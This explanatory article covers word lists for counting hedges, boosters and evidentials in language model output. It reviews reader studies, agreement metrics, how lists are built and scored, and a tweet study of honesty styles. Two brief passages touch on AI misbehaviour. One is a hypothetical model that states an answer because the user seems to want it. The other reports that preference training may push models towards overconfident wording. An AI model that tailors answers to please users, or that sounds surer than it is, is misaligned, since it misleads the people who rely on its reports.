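# Word lists for detecting hedging, certainty and evidence in language model outputs

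## What are epistemic markers, and what can a list of them measure?

An epistemic marker is a word or phrase, such as "perhaps", "clearly" or "according to Wikipedia", that shows how sure a speaker is of a claim or what the speaker bases it on. Linguists have studied these markers since the 1970s, and researchers now count them in the output of large language models. They usually do this with a word list (also called a lexicon or dictionary), which is a fixed set of words or patterns under a label such as "hedge". A program searches a text for the items on the list and counts each occurrence as a match, whatever the word means in context. Researchers then treat the number of matches as a sign of doubt or confidence, and sometimes of honesty.

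Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, gave language models trivia questions with the correct answers and asked for fifty responses to each, ranging from full confidence to a refusal to reply. One question was how old the pianist Ken Noda was when Ronald and Nancy Reagan invited him to perform at the White House. A confident response reads "He got the invitation to perform from the Reagans at age 20." A low-confidence response reads "I believe Ken Noda might have been 20 when he received the invitation." Both give the same age, but a reader of the first will probably take the matter as settled, while a reader of the second will gather that the speaker's memory is shaky, and the reader may look it up.

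Experiments with readers support this, though the size of the effect varies widely. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. For one group, half of the engine's answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group rated their confidence in the engine's answers at 3.66 out of 5 and agreed with the engine 74.8% of the time, compared with 3.95 and 80.9% for people who saw no such phrases. The gap is far wider in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which compares doubtful openings with emphatic ones. People relied on 4% of the answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's".

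### Types of marker

A hedge, such as "perhaps", "might" or "I think", weakens commitment to a claim. A booster, such as "undoubtedly" or "I am certain", strengthens it. An evidential names or implies the source of the claim, as in "Wikipedia says", "I heard" or "apparently". Factive verbs such as "know" and "realize" are less explicit markers, which presuppose that the clause after them is true. This is why "he realizes that Madrid is the capital of France" sounds wrong, while "he believes that Madrid is the capital of France" can accurately report someone's mistake.

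Evidentials have no fixed place on a scale of certainty. "Ken Noda was reportedly 20" is weaker than "Ken Noda was 20", but the same claim citing a published biography would be stronger than both.

Early work on hedges was more about categories than doubt. George Lakoff argued in 1973 that membership in a category such as "bird" comes in degrees, and that expressions like "sort of" make statements fuzzier or less fuzzy. In 1982 Ellen Prince and colleagues separated approximators, which change the content of a claim ("he was about 20"), from shields, which keep the content but weaken the speaker's commitment to it ("I think he was 20"). The difference matters when counting hedges, because a speaker can be certain that somebody was about 20. From the 1990s the applied linguist Ken Hyland described hedges and boosters in academic prose, and his inventories are still used as word lists. Terranova,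 Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found at least one of Hyland's hedge terms in 67.5% of a language model's English answers. The answers ranged from very doubtful to confident, so some of those without a hedge term did not need one.

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, applied this linguistics to language models. They divided markers into weakeners and strengtheners, coded them for further features (factive verbs, evidentials, a named source, first-person pronouns) and wrote fifty templates. They tested markers in the prompt, not in the model's output. A question such as "What is the capital of France?" was followed by "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", and the model had to continue. GPT-3's average accuracy over four sets of questions was 47% after weakeners and 40% after strengtheners. Factive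 verbs caused most of the drop. After "We realize it's", the model named the right capital 14% of the time, while many other templates gave a perfect score on the same questions. Evidentials raised accuracy in three of the four sets.

Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. In its pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, "I'm sure" and "It must be" occurred 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" occurred 222 times per million words in questions and 436 times in answers. People who ask for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people who offer help soften their advice. Even "100%" was a poor sign of certainty. Of 100 sampled uses, 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed complete certainty. The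 accuracy figures come from models that have long been replaced by newer ones. The corpus counts are still relevant, and they are a problem for word lists because hedges in that material were more common among the people supplying the answers.

Researchers also disagree about where some expressions belong. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) puts "think" and "believe" among the factive verbs, although neither verb presupposes that what follows is true. "I think" is a shield under the definition that Zhou and colleagues use. Word lists based on these two papers could therefore put the same phrase in opposite categories.

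### Four things a count may stand for

A count of hedges directly measures only which words occur in a text. People can also use it to measure expressed confidence (how sure the text sounds to a reader), internal confidence (how sure the model is) or honesty, but each of these uses needs an assumption that counting cannot test. Much of the trouble with word lists comes from confusing these uses.

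Using a word list to measure expressed confidence assumes that readers interpret each item as the list does, and that the rest of the text does not change their impression much. This is roughly right on average. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed people messages from an AI that was following a human partner's instructions to place puzzle pieces. When the AI described the chosen piece more precisely, its apparent confidence stayed at about 86 out of 100. Hedges on the wrong placements lowered the average to 58.5.

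The assumption is much weaker in single cases. Ulmer and colleagues report studies in which people understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages for a range instead of a single number, and the average range for English phrases was 23 percentage points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values than most others to the most doubtful phrases, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to confident ones. A list's scores may therefore not apply in another language, even if the list is translated carefully.

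Phrases that a list would treat as equivalent can also affect readers differently. When Kim and colleagues' search engine used impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but", the drop in confidence was smaller and not statistically significant. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the length of a model's explanations independently of their stated confidence. Longer explanations made readers more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

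Inferring a model's internal confidence from the confidence it expresses assumes that its wording reflects its internal state. Researchers estimate that state from token probabilities, the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word or piece of a word, or from how consistently it repeats an answer. The Ken Noda sentences show how easily wording and state can differ. The model that wrote "might have been 20" had the correct age in its prompt and hedged because the instructions called for ten low-confidence versions. Readers cannot see this. In the puzzle study, a hedge cut apparent confidence from 86.5 to 36.3 on a wrong placement and from 87.5 to 35.2 on a correct placement, where the hedge was misplaced. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier research for not separating performed hesitancy from the real marking of doubt. A word list cannot separate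 them either, because both use the same words.

Honesty is agreement between what a speaker asserts and what the speaker believes, whereas truthfulness is agreement between what the speaker asserts and the facts. Suppose the correct answer to the Noda question is 20, but a model's settled answer is 18. Writing "18" would be honest but false, while writing "20" because the user seems to want that number would be true but dishonest. Neither answer contains a hedge or a booster, so a word list scores them the same.

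A test of honesty therefore needs evidence from outside the sentence about what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests models for lying, follows a definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker knows or believes to be false and intends the receiver to accept as true. According to the paper, a model that believes a fact will recall it when asked directly and use it in related situations.

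Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) define honesty more broadly in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*. They require a model to express what it knows faithfully and to have self-knowledge, which includes conveying uncertainty where necessary. Hedges bear more directly on honesty in this sense, because a model that is unsure but answers without hedging has already failed to be honest. But counting hedges does not show whether the model was unsure.

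### Precision, recall, kappa and AUC

Researchers check a list by comparing its matches with human labels. In the invented example below, a person has read 200 sentences from model answers and labeled each one as hedged or not hedged. The list flags a sentence if the sentence contains at least one of its entries.

| | Person: hedged | Person: not hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List: match | 40 | 20 | 60 |
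| List: no match | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are hedged, here 40 of 60, or 0.67. Recall is the share of hedged sentences that the list flags, here 40 of 50, or 0.80. The list misses the other ten. If it contained only single words, such as "perhaps" and "might", it would miss a sentence like "As far as I know, he was 20".

Precision depends on how common hedging is in the material. If only 10 of the 200 sentences were hedged and the list kept the same rates of hits and false alarms, it would flag about 8 of them along with about 25 others, and precision would fall to 0.24. So precision measured on one kind of text is a poor estimate of precision on another, even if the words mean the same thing in both.

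Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers after subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. The list and the person agree on 170 of 200 sentences, or 85%. Since the list flags 30% of sentences and the person 25%, chance alone would give 60% agreement. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain:

κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.63

An empty list would flag nothing, so it would agree with the person on 75% of the sentences but have a kappa of 0. Researchers also compute kappa between two people's labels to check whether human labels are consistent enough to use as a standard.

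AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also AUROC) evaluates scores rather than yes-or-no labels. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The table contains 7,500 pairs of one hedged and one unhedged sentence. The list ranks 5,200 pairs correctly and 200 wrongly, and the other 2,100 are ties. With the usual half credit for ties, the AUC is 0.83. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives ties no credit, which would make it 0.69. The choice hardly matters for token probabilities, because exact ties are rare. But word lists produce many ties, since most short sentences score zero, so a study that reports an AUC for a list ought to state how it counts them.

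Steyvers and colleagues used AUC to compare internal with perceived confidence. The models' own probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. Readers who saw only the models' default explanations reached 0.59 or 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The explanations failed to convey most of the information about likely errors that the probabilities contained.

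### Why researchers use lists

The two main alternatives to word lists are trained classifiers and LLM judges. A trained classifier is a model that learns from human-labelled examples how to categorise new text. An LLM judge is a language model that labels or rates text according to written instructions. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt for an LLM judge to extract every hedge from a sentence. The prompt's worked examples include "sounds familiar" and "is what comes to mind", which few fixed lists would contain. They also include "I know for a fact", so the prompt counts boosters as hedges too.

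Lists are cheap, but a small trained model can be too, so price is a reason to choose a list mainly where nobody has labelled examples yet. Tao and colleagues paid about three dollars and waited more than ten minutes for a GPT-5 judge to score the answers to one set of factual questions. Their own small model did the same job in 1.3 seconds at almost no cost. They trained the better version of that model on human ratings, of which they had gathered 50,000 in all.

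A stronger reason to use a word list is that it gives the same count on the same text in any year, while the model behind a commercial service may change or disappear. Because of this, Zhou and colleagues recorded the months in which they queried each model.

Readers can also inspect a list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gives its lists in full: twelve hedge items, including "might", "perhaps" and "seem", and seven boosters. The hedge list has no matches in the plain Ken Noda answer and one, "might", in the other. It doesn't include "I believe", but anyone who thinks it should can add the phrase and run the count again.

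## How is a word list built and turned into a score?

Researchers usually borrow the entries for a word list from linguists or psychologists, collect them from text written by language models, or ask readers how confident various expressions sound. They then need rules for finding matches in a text and turning the matches into a score. The rules matter about as much as the entries, and the same sentence can score as confident, neutral or doubtful depending on which rules a researcher picks.

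### Lists from linguistics and psychology

Ken Hyland's best-known word list is an appendix to his 2005 book *Metadiscourse*, which is about how writers comment on their own text and guide readers through it. The appendix has about a hundred hedges and about sixty boosters, counting forms such as "suggest" and "suggests" separately. The hedges include "perhaps", "may", "in my view" and "to my knowledge", as well as approximators such as "about" and frequency words such as "often" and "usually". The boosters include "clearly", "definitely" and "of course".

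The boosters also include "think" and "believe". In academic prose, "we believe" can introduce a position that writers are ready to defend, but "I think" sounds less confident coming from a chatbot. In the reader experiment from *Relying on the Unreliable*, 44% of people relied on an answer that began "I think it's", compared with 88% for "I'm sure it's".

Psychologist James Pennebaker and his colleagues developed Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program for studying people's thoughts and feelings through the words they use. It reports the percentage of words in a text that belong to each category. In the 2015 edition, the category for tentativeness has 178 entries, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and the one for certainty has 113, such as "always" and "never". These categories are broad. The "never" in "She never called" counts towards certainty, although the sentence hardly sounds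 more certain than "She didn't call".

Researchers who borrow a category may have to cut words from it to suit their own material. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* studies how four models judge everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and explain their verdicts. The researchers modelled their lists on LIWC's two categories but made them far shorter. They considered adding "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges and checked 200 random uses by hand. About two-thirds were plain assertions, such as "Your reaction is reasonable", and the rest were phrases like "It's reasonable to feel upset". None of the 200 expressed uncertainty, so the researchers left the three words out. They also excluded "would" and "should", which express obligations or hypothetical cases, and words that organize a text, such as "however".

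Borrowed lists tend to miss the stock phrases of chatbots, which did not exist when Hyland made his list. Two of the most common hedges in the model answers from *Relying on the Unreliable* were "I'm not sure" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer". Hyland lists neither phrase as a hedge, but he lists "sure" as a booster, so a program that looks for single words and ignores negation would count "I'm not sure" as a sign of confidence.

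### Lists collected from model text

*Relying on the Unreliable* built its list from the models' own answers. Between June and November 2023, the researchers put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. They asked each question with 49 different prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries. Most of the prompts told the model to express how certain it was.

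The researchers read through answers, noted the expressions they found and wrote search patterns to detect them automatically. They then checked a random sample of 100 detected expressions by hand and repeated the process. After six rounds, more than 90% of the sample was correct. The final list had 76 boosters and 105 hedges. The 90% figure measures precision but not recall, because the sample could not include expressions that the patterns missed.

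When the prompt contained only the question, just 5% of answers had any epistemic marker. Across the other prompts, 20% of answers had boosters and 14% had hedges. Of the answers with a booster, 47% were wrong, compared with 68% of those with a hedge, so the wording carried some information about accuracy, but a booster was not a reliable sign that an answer was correct. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so these percentages are out of date.

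The list also reflects the prompts the researchers used. One prompt asked the model to "provide your certainty level", and "certainty level: high" became one of the most frequent boosters, with 1,110 occurrences. People who ask a chatbot an ordinary question will rarely see that phrase. The researchers advise adapting the list before using it on different material.

In the same study, the researchers also ran their patterns on several public collections of preference data, which are pairs of texts in which people have marked the one they prefer. Developers often train models on such pairs. The researchers found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones, and concluded that people's dislike of hedges helps make models overconfident. The GPT and LLaMA-2 models they compared fit this explanation, since versions without training on human preferences used more hedges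 than boosters, and versions with it used more boosters than hedges. But the difference in the preference data is only about half a percentage point, and the researchers had checked their patterns on answers to multiple-choice questions, not on these texts.

*TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a small, cheap model work through a problem and calls in a larger model when the small one seems to be stuck. One sign of this is a run of listed phrases, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", in the small model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer.

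To find phrases that convey hesitation, Zhao and colleagues took 960 reasoning traces that two small models had written for problems from a high-school mathematics competition. They prompted a larger model to pick out the steps in which the small models hesitated or made no progress. They then counted the phrases in those steps, read the frequent ones in context, and kept those that consistently conveyed hesitation. The resulting list has about twenty entries, including "maybe", "not sure", "on the other hand" and "let me reconsider".

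This list also includes "actually", which Hyland classes as a booster. Both choices make sense for their texts, because an academic who writes "this is actually the case" is insisting on a point, while a model that begins a step with "Actually" is often about to correct itself.

The list worked reasonably well. In one test, the system solved 23.3% of the competition problems when it ignored the hesitation phrases and 29.6% when it used them to decide when to call for help. It called for help at fewer than 5% of the steps. This is evidence that help is useful at those steps, but it doesn't show that the small model was unsure there. A comparison with help at randomly chosen steps would show how much the phrases contribute.

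A list from this kind of search reflects how particular models write on a particular task. "Hmm" may be common in a mathematical reasoning trace and almost absent from a finished answer to a medical question. Counting phrases also leaves out rare expressions, even those that clearly express doubt. If a model chooses the passages, it may choose poorly. When Zhao and colleagues had the model QwQ-32B grade individual reasoning steps, it rejected 53% of the steps it had written itself. Grading steps is a different task from spotting hesitation, but the result is a good reason to compare such a model's choices with those of human readers.

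### Lists with a confidence value for each expression

An ordinary list puts each expression in a single category, even if readers find it somewhere in between. In the experiment from *Relying on the Unreliable*, 52% of people relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 64% on "I'm fairly certain it's", so both are hard to classify as simply a hedge or a booster. A graded list instead gives each expression a number for how confident it sounds.

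People in the same experiment relied on statements with no marker 86% of the time, nearly as often as on statements with boosters (89%) and far more often than on statements with hedges (10%). A word list gives an unmarked statement a score of zero, but these readers treated it almost like a confident statement, not as a midpoint between doubt and confidence.

Earlier researchers often used an online survey about only 18 phrases, such as "highly likely" and "about even". Tao and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 answers from 40,000 that models had written at five levels of confidence, and had five people rate how confident each one sounded, from 0 to 100. "I would say Zerxus is 6 feet in height" received ratings between 55 and 70, averaging 62. "I'm positive that the founding year of Pajarito, Boyacá, is 1853" averaged 90.

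The researchers then filtered the ratings. They identified the raters who had followed the instructions most reliably, calculated those raters' average for each of the five levels, and discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from that average. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and only 1,622 sentences still had the required minimum of three. The filter removes careless answers, but it must also remove some from people who sincerely understood a phrase differently, so the final ratings show more agreement than there really was. Coverage is also uneven, with 988 sentences from the moderate level, 64 from the highest and 11 refusals.

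Averaging hides disagreement even without a filter. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable ratings for "I believe the answer is apple". Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, try to preserve this information by giving each expression a range of values in the form of a Beta distribution. This is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β:

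mean = α / (α + β)

concentration = α + β

The higher the concentration, the more closely the ratings cluster around the mean. For example, Beta(6, 4) and Beta(60, 40) both have a mean of 0.6, but their standard deviations are about 0.15 and 0.05. Two expressions with these distributions would sound equally confident on average, but readers would agree much more about the second.

To build the lexicon, Yeh and colleagues prompted a language model for expressions ranging from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt". Another model put each expression into 20 sentences that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home". Three small models then each scored every sentence three times, giving up to 180 scores per expression. The researchers fitted a Beta distribution to these scores.

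So the width of each curve reflects variation across models, sentences and repeated runs, not disagreement between people. On the sentences from Tao and colleagues, the three models' scores followed the human averages fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean exactly the same order). This is a weaker check than it appears, because the models' prompt already contained examples of those human ratings.

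The two groups also disagree about how to score a refusal. Tao and colleagues told their raters to give a 0 to any answer that refused the question. Yeh and colleagues told their models to score a refusal near 100 if it firmly pointed out a lack of information. "I don't have sufficient information to answer that question" could therefore be at the bottom of one scale and near the top of the other. Both scores make sense, because the speaker expresses no confidence in any answer but sounds quite sure that they don't have one.

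Graded lists are incomplete, like other lists, and Yeh and colleagues say theirs covers only common expressions. Graded lists also don't specify how to combine several expressions in one sentence. "I think he was probably 20" sounds less confident than "He was probably 20", but there is no obvious formula for calculating its value from those of "I think" and "probably". Both groups score answers without looking up phrases. Tao and colleagues trained a small model on whole sentences, and Yeh and colleagues have language models rate the whole answer. Yeh and colleagues use their lexicon to find phrases that match a target level of confidence. A program picks the five expressions whose distributions are closest to the target, and a language model rewrites the answer with their help.

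### Finding the matches

The published rules of *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* are a good example of scoring with an ordinary list. They apply to the following entries:

| Category | Entries |
|---|---|
| Hedges | seem\*, appear\*, might, could, may, perhaps, possibly, maybe, probably, likely, unclear, uncertain |
| Boosters | clearly, obviously, definitely, certainly, undoubtedly, unquestionably, absolutely |

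The program first removes any verdict label from the start of the explanation, converts the text to lower case, and splits it at the spaces to count the words. Because the text is in lower case, "Perhaps" at the start of a sentence counts as a match, but so does "May" when it means the month.

Next, the program looks for each entry as a whole word, so a match must begin and end at a word boundary. Without this rule, "likely" would also match the last six letters of "unlikely", and "may" would match the beginning of "maybe", so one hedge would count twice. With the rule, "unlikely" doesn't affect the score, because it isn't an entry.

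An asterisk is a wildcard that stands for any ending, so the single entry "seem\*" matches "seem", "seems", "seemed" and "seemingly". A stem can also match words that have little to do with doubt, such as "appearance" for "appear\*".

The program then deletes a match if a negation ("not", "no", "never", "neither", "nor" or "n't") occurs among the three words before it, so "not clearly" counts as neither a booster nor a hedge. The rule ignores grammar. In "No doubt she clearly meant well", the program deletes "clearly" because "no" is three words before it, although the speaker meant it as a booster. In "I don't think that this was clearly wrong", the negation is too far away, so "clearly" counts as a booster although the speaker is expressing doubt.

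The score includes words inside quotations. If a model quotes the narrator's words "I definitely told her", "definitely" counts towards the model's own confidence. The researchers looked at some explanations and found that quotations were rare and made little difference. The same rule could badly distort the score for a summary of an interview or a court case.

Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" leave the score unchanged, because every entry is a single word.

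### Turning matches into a number

The simplest score is a raw count of matches, but longer texts tend to have more of them. Suppose a model gives one answer of 50 words with 2 hedges and another of 500 words with 10. The raw count makes the long answer look more doubtful. Researchers can correct for length by dividing by the number of words. The short answer then looks more doubtful, with 4 hedges per 100 words compared with 2 for the long one.

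The number of hedges per 100 words is unstable for very short texts. A single "may" gives a ten-word answer a score of 10 and a hundred-word answer a score of 1. For this reason, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* excludes explanations of fewer than 20 words.

Another option is an any-match flag, which records only whether a text contains at least one entry. The 20% and 14% figures from *Relying on the Unreliable* are of this type. Zhao and colleagues also flag each reasoning step this way, and their program calls the larger model after three flagged steps in a row. Flags are easy to understand, and repetition doesn't affect them. But they depend on length even more than raw counts do, in that nearly every long text gets flagged. If each word had a 1% chance of being a hedge, a 20-word text would have an 18% chance of being flagged and a 200-word text would have an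 87% chance.

Finally, researchers can combine hedges and boosters into one score. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* uses the difference between them per 100 words:

net stance = (boosters − hedges) / words × 100

A positive score means that boosters outnumber hedges. The difference makes it easy to compare many texts, but one "possibly" cancels one "absolutely". A text with five hedges and five boosters gets the same score as a text with none, although the two would read very differently. Reporting both densities next to the difference avoids this problem.

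Some researchers have scored texts against dictionaries of belief and fact words by comparing word vectors instead of matching words. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning.

### One sentence under different rules

The effect of these choices is easy to see in an invented sentence of 19 words:

"It may be that Smith clearly meant well, but I think the evidence is not clearly on his side."

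The sentence is tentative throughout. The speaker allows that Smith may have meant well, and cautiously suggests that the evidence doesn't clearly favour him. Under the published rules, "may" is a hedge and the first "clearly" is a booster. "I think" isn't on the list. The second "clearly" follows "not", so the program deletes it, even though "not clearly" expresses doubt. That leaves one hedge and one booster, so the net stance is zero.

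The table shows what happens if a researcher changes the rules or the list.

| Rules | Hedges | Boosters | Net stance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published lists and rules | 1 | 1 | 0 | Neutral |
| No negation rule | 1 | 2 | +5.3 | Confident |
| "I think" added to the hedges | 2 | 1 | −5.3 | Doubtful |
| Negated boosters counted as hedges | 2 | 1 | −5.3 | Doubtful |
| "I think" added and negated boosters counted as hedges | 3 | 1 | −10.5 | Doubtful |
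| Hyland's lists, no negation rule | 1 | 3 | +10.5 | Confident |

Hyland's lists produce the most confident score because "think" is one of his boosters and both uses of "clearly" count. Adding "I think" to the hedges and reversing negated boosters gives the score that best fits the sentence, but this doesn't make those rules right in general. "I think" can also introduce a firm opinion, and "not obviously" may be a polite way to contradict somebody.

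The result also depends on the type of score. With the published lists, any-match flags for hedges and boosters mark the sentence as both hedged and boosted. The hesitation list from Zhao and colleagues has "maybe", "might be" and "could be", but not "may be", so their flag finds no hesitation. If the sentence were a complete explanation, the published rules would exclude it because it is one word short of their minimum.

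If the sentence were part of a 100-word explanation with no other matches, its "may" would produce a score of 1 hedge per 100 words instead of 5.3. A score for one sentence is therefore close to meaningless, and researchers use these rules to compare averages over thousands of texts. They hope that most of the errors cancel out, which happens only if errors are about equally common in the groups they compare.

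### What the moral-judgement counts found

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested whether a model explains its verdict more confidently when the same story is told differently. A separate model rewrote 2,939 forum posts in eleven ways. Some rewrites changed a trivial detail, some added a sentence blaming or defending the narrator, and some changed the point of view. For each rewrite, the researchers took the net stance of a model's explanation for the rewritten post and subtracted the net stance of the same model's explanation for the original.

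| Change to the post | Change in net stance |
|---|---|
| Trivial edits | −0.025 to 0 |
| Added sentence against the narrator | −0.014 to −0.046 |
| Added sentence for the narrator | +0.013 to +0.031 |
| First person, without the forum's jargon | +0.048 |
| Third person ("the main person") | +0.082 |

The models sounded slightly less confident when the narrator reported that other people disapproved, and more confident when the story was in the third person. The effect of point of view, which the researchers call substantial, is tiny in absolute terms. Their full collection has about 15 million words in 164,000 explanations, or roughly 91 words each, so a change of 0.082 per 100 words means one extra booster, or one fewer hedge, in about every 13 explanations. With nearly 12,000 explanations for each type of rewrite, an average difference this small could still be reliable, but nobody would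 notice it in a single answer.

The trivial edits provide a baseline for noise because they shouldn't affect confidence. They still moved the score by up to 0.025, more than the weakest effects of blaming or defending the narrator, so those effects could easily be noise. The third-person effect is more than three times as large as the largest effect of the trivial edits, but its cause is uncertain because the models also received differently worded instructions for each point of view, which may have influenced the style of the explanations.

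First-person stories made the explanations more hedged than third-person stories did, but more confident than the original posts did. In one passage, the researchers write that first-person stories lead to more hedged explanations, which is true only in comparison with third-person stories.

Effects of this size also depend heavily on which words are on the list. The three words the researchers excluded, "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", each occurred between 0.16 and 0.43 times per 100 words. If the most frequent of them had stayed on the list of hedges, a one-fifth drop in its use would have changed the net stance by about as much as the third-person rewrites did. A study could then have reported a rise in confidence when the models had only called people's reactions reasonable less often.

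The researchers applied the same approach to reasoning traces from three models and compared the results with labels from an LLM judge. QwQ-32B had the highest density of hedges, at 3.91 per 100 words. But the judge found that the model seriously tested its own reasoning, in a way that could have changed the verdict, in only 14% of its traces, versus 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Phrases like "but wait" made QwQ-32B's reasoning look more careful than it was.

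They also used a list of phrases to find where a model first took a side. When they measured from the start of the trace and defined "early" as the first 15%, the model took a side early in only 8.9% of traces. But many traces begin with a long summary of the story, in which there is nothing to decide. When they skipped the summary and defined "early" as the first third of the rest, the figure rose to 58.2%, almost the same as the LLM judge's 58.3%.

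## How were word lists used to separate two kinds of honesty?

*From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2023) uses word lists to study how politicians present themselves as honest. It analyses about 3.9 million tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2011 and 2022. The researchers wanted to explain why, at various points in Donald Trump's presidency, about 75% of Republicans told pollsters that he was honest, although the Washington Post's fact checkers counted more than 30,000 false or misleading claims by him. They suggest that many people call a politician honest for speaking his mind, whether or not he gets the facts right.

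In belief-speaking, the speaker sincerely expresses beliefs and feelings, without regard to accuracy. In fact-speaking, the speaker looks for accurate information and adjusts beliefs to fit it. A senator who says "I feel in my gut that this bill will ruin our farmers" is belief-speaking, and one who says "The department's figures show that farm incomes will fall" is fact-speaking. Either statement could be false, and either senator could be lying. The two "kinds of honesty" are therefore styles of speech, and a high score for either doesn't show that speakers believe what they assert.

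### Building the two lists

The researchers began with words they thought typical of each style, such as "believe", "feel" and "opinion" for belief-speaking and "evidence", "fact" and "proof" for fact-speaking. They then expanded both lists by computer, adding words whose vectors were very similar to those of the starting words and looking for pairs of English words that share a translation in other languages. Manchu, Kildin Sami and Nenets, for example, each use one word for both "air" and "breath", which suggests that the two meanings are related. The researchers then removed duplicates, variants such as "conveys" and words that appeared on both lists, which left 98 candidates.

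Fifty people then rated every candidate word twice from 1 to 5, once for how well it represented belief-speaking and once for fact-speaking. A word stayed on its list if its two ratings differed significantly in the expected direction, and moved to the other list if they differed significantly in the opposite direction. The study's preprint, Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022), gives the result for each word. It has the same title as the study but calls fact-speaking "truth-seeking".

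| Result | Words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in place | 61 | "believe", "feel", "obviously"; "evidence", "proof", "verify" |
| Changed sides | 13 | "claim", "suggest" and "judge" (to belief-speaking); "observe" (to fact-speaking) |
| Dropped | 24 | "clearly", "undoubtedly", "honestly", "testimony" |

This left 37 words on each list. The researchers had expected "claim" and "suggest" to indicate fact-speaking, perhaps because scientists use them to report findings, but the raters associated both words with belief.

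The belief-speaking list includes both hedges, such as "probably", "seem" and "suppose", and boosters, such as "obviously", "surely" and "of course", so a high score doesn't show whether a speaker sounds sure. Most entries on the fact-speaking list name objects and activities connected with inquiry, such as "sample", "inspect", "track" and "quiz", and are not epistemic markers.

The raters also saw each word on its own, so they could not tell whether "trial" meant a medical experiment or a court case. The test for each word allowed a 5% risk of a false positive, with no adjustment for running 98 tests. "Position" and "contention" only just made the belief-speaking list, with p-values of about 0.046, and a stricter test would have rejected them.

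### Scoring a text with word vectors

*Beyond Honesty*, a post for general readers, gives two reasons for not counting the words from each list. Counting cannot separate the styles if a tweet has the same number of words from both lists, and it misses tweets that express a closely related idea without using any listed word. Both problems would be common because most tweets are very short.

They instead used a method called distributed dictionary representation. It relies on word vectors, which a program learns from a large collection of text by tracking which words occur near each other. Words that occur in similar surroundings, such as "evidence" and "proof", get similar vectors. The method has three steps:

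1. Average the vectors of all the words on a list.
2. Average the vectors of all the words in a text.
3. Calculate the cosine of the angle between the two averages.

If **d** is the average for the list and **t** the average for the text, the score is

D = cos(**t**, **d**) = (**t** · **d**) / (‖**t**‖ ‖**d**‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Each tweet gets one score for belief-speaking and another for fact-speaking.

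Real word vectors often have 300 numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. Suppose that "evidence" is (5, 1) and "proof" is (3, 1), while "believe" is (1, 3) and "feel" is (1, 5). If these were the only words on the lists, the average would be (4, 1) for fact-speaking and (1, 4) for belief-speaking. Now take the text "Laboratory results", with "laboratory" at (4, 1) and "results" at (2, 1). Its average is (3, 1), so its scores are

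fact-speaking: (3 × 4 + 1 × 1) / (√10 × √17) ≈ 0.997

belief-speaking: (3 × 1 + 1 × 4) / (√10 × √17) ≈ 0.537

The text contains no word from either list, so a simple count would have given it zero for both, but the method still scores it as closer to fact-speaking.

### What averaging loses

The price of this flexibility is that an average ignores grammar. Suppose that "there", "is" and "no" all have the vector (1, 1), since they occur in every kind of text. The scores for a claim and its denial are then almost the same:

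| Text | Average vector | Fact-speaking | Belief-speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is evidence" | (2.33, 1) | 0.987 | 0.605 |
| "There is no evidence" | (2, 1) | 0.976 | 0.651 |

The small difference comes from adding another common word, not from negation. "There is now evidence" would get the same scores as the denial if "now" had the same vector as "no". Many programs also discard very common words, often including "no" and "not", before averaging. In that case only "evidence" is left, so the two sentences get identical scores.

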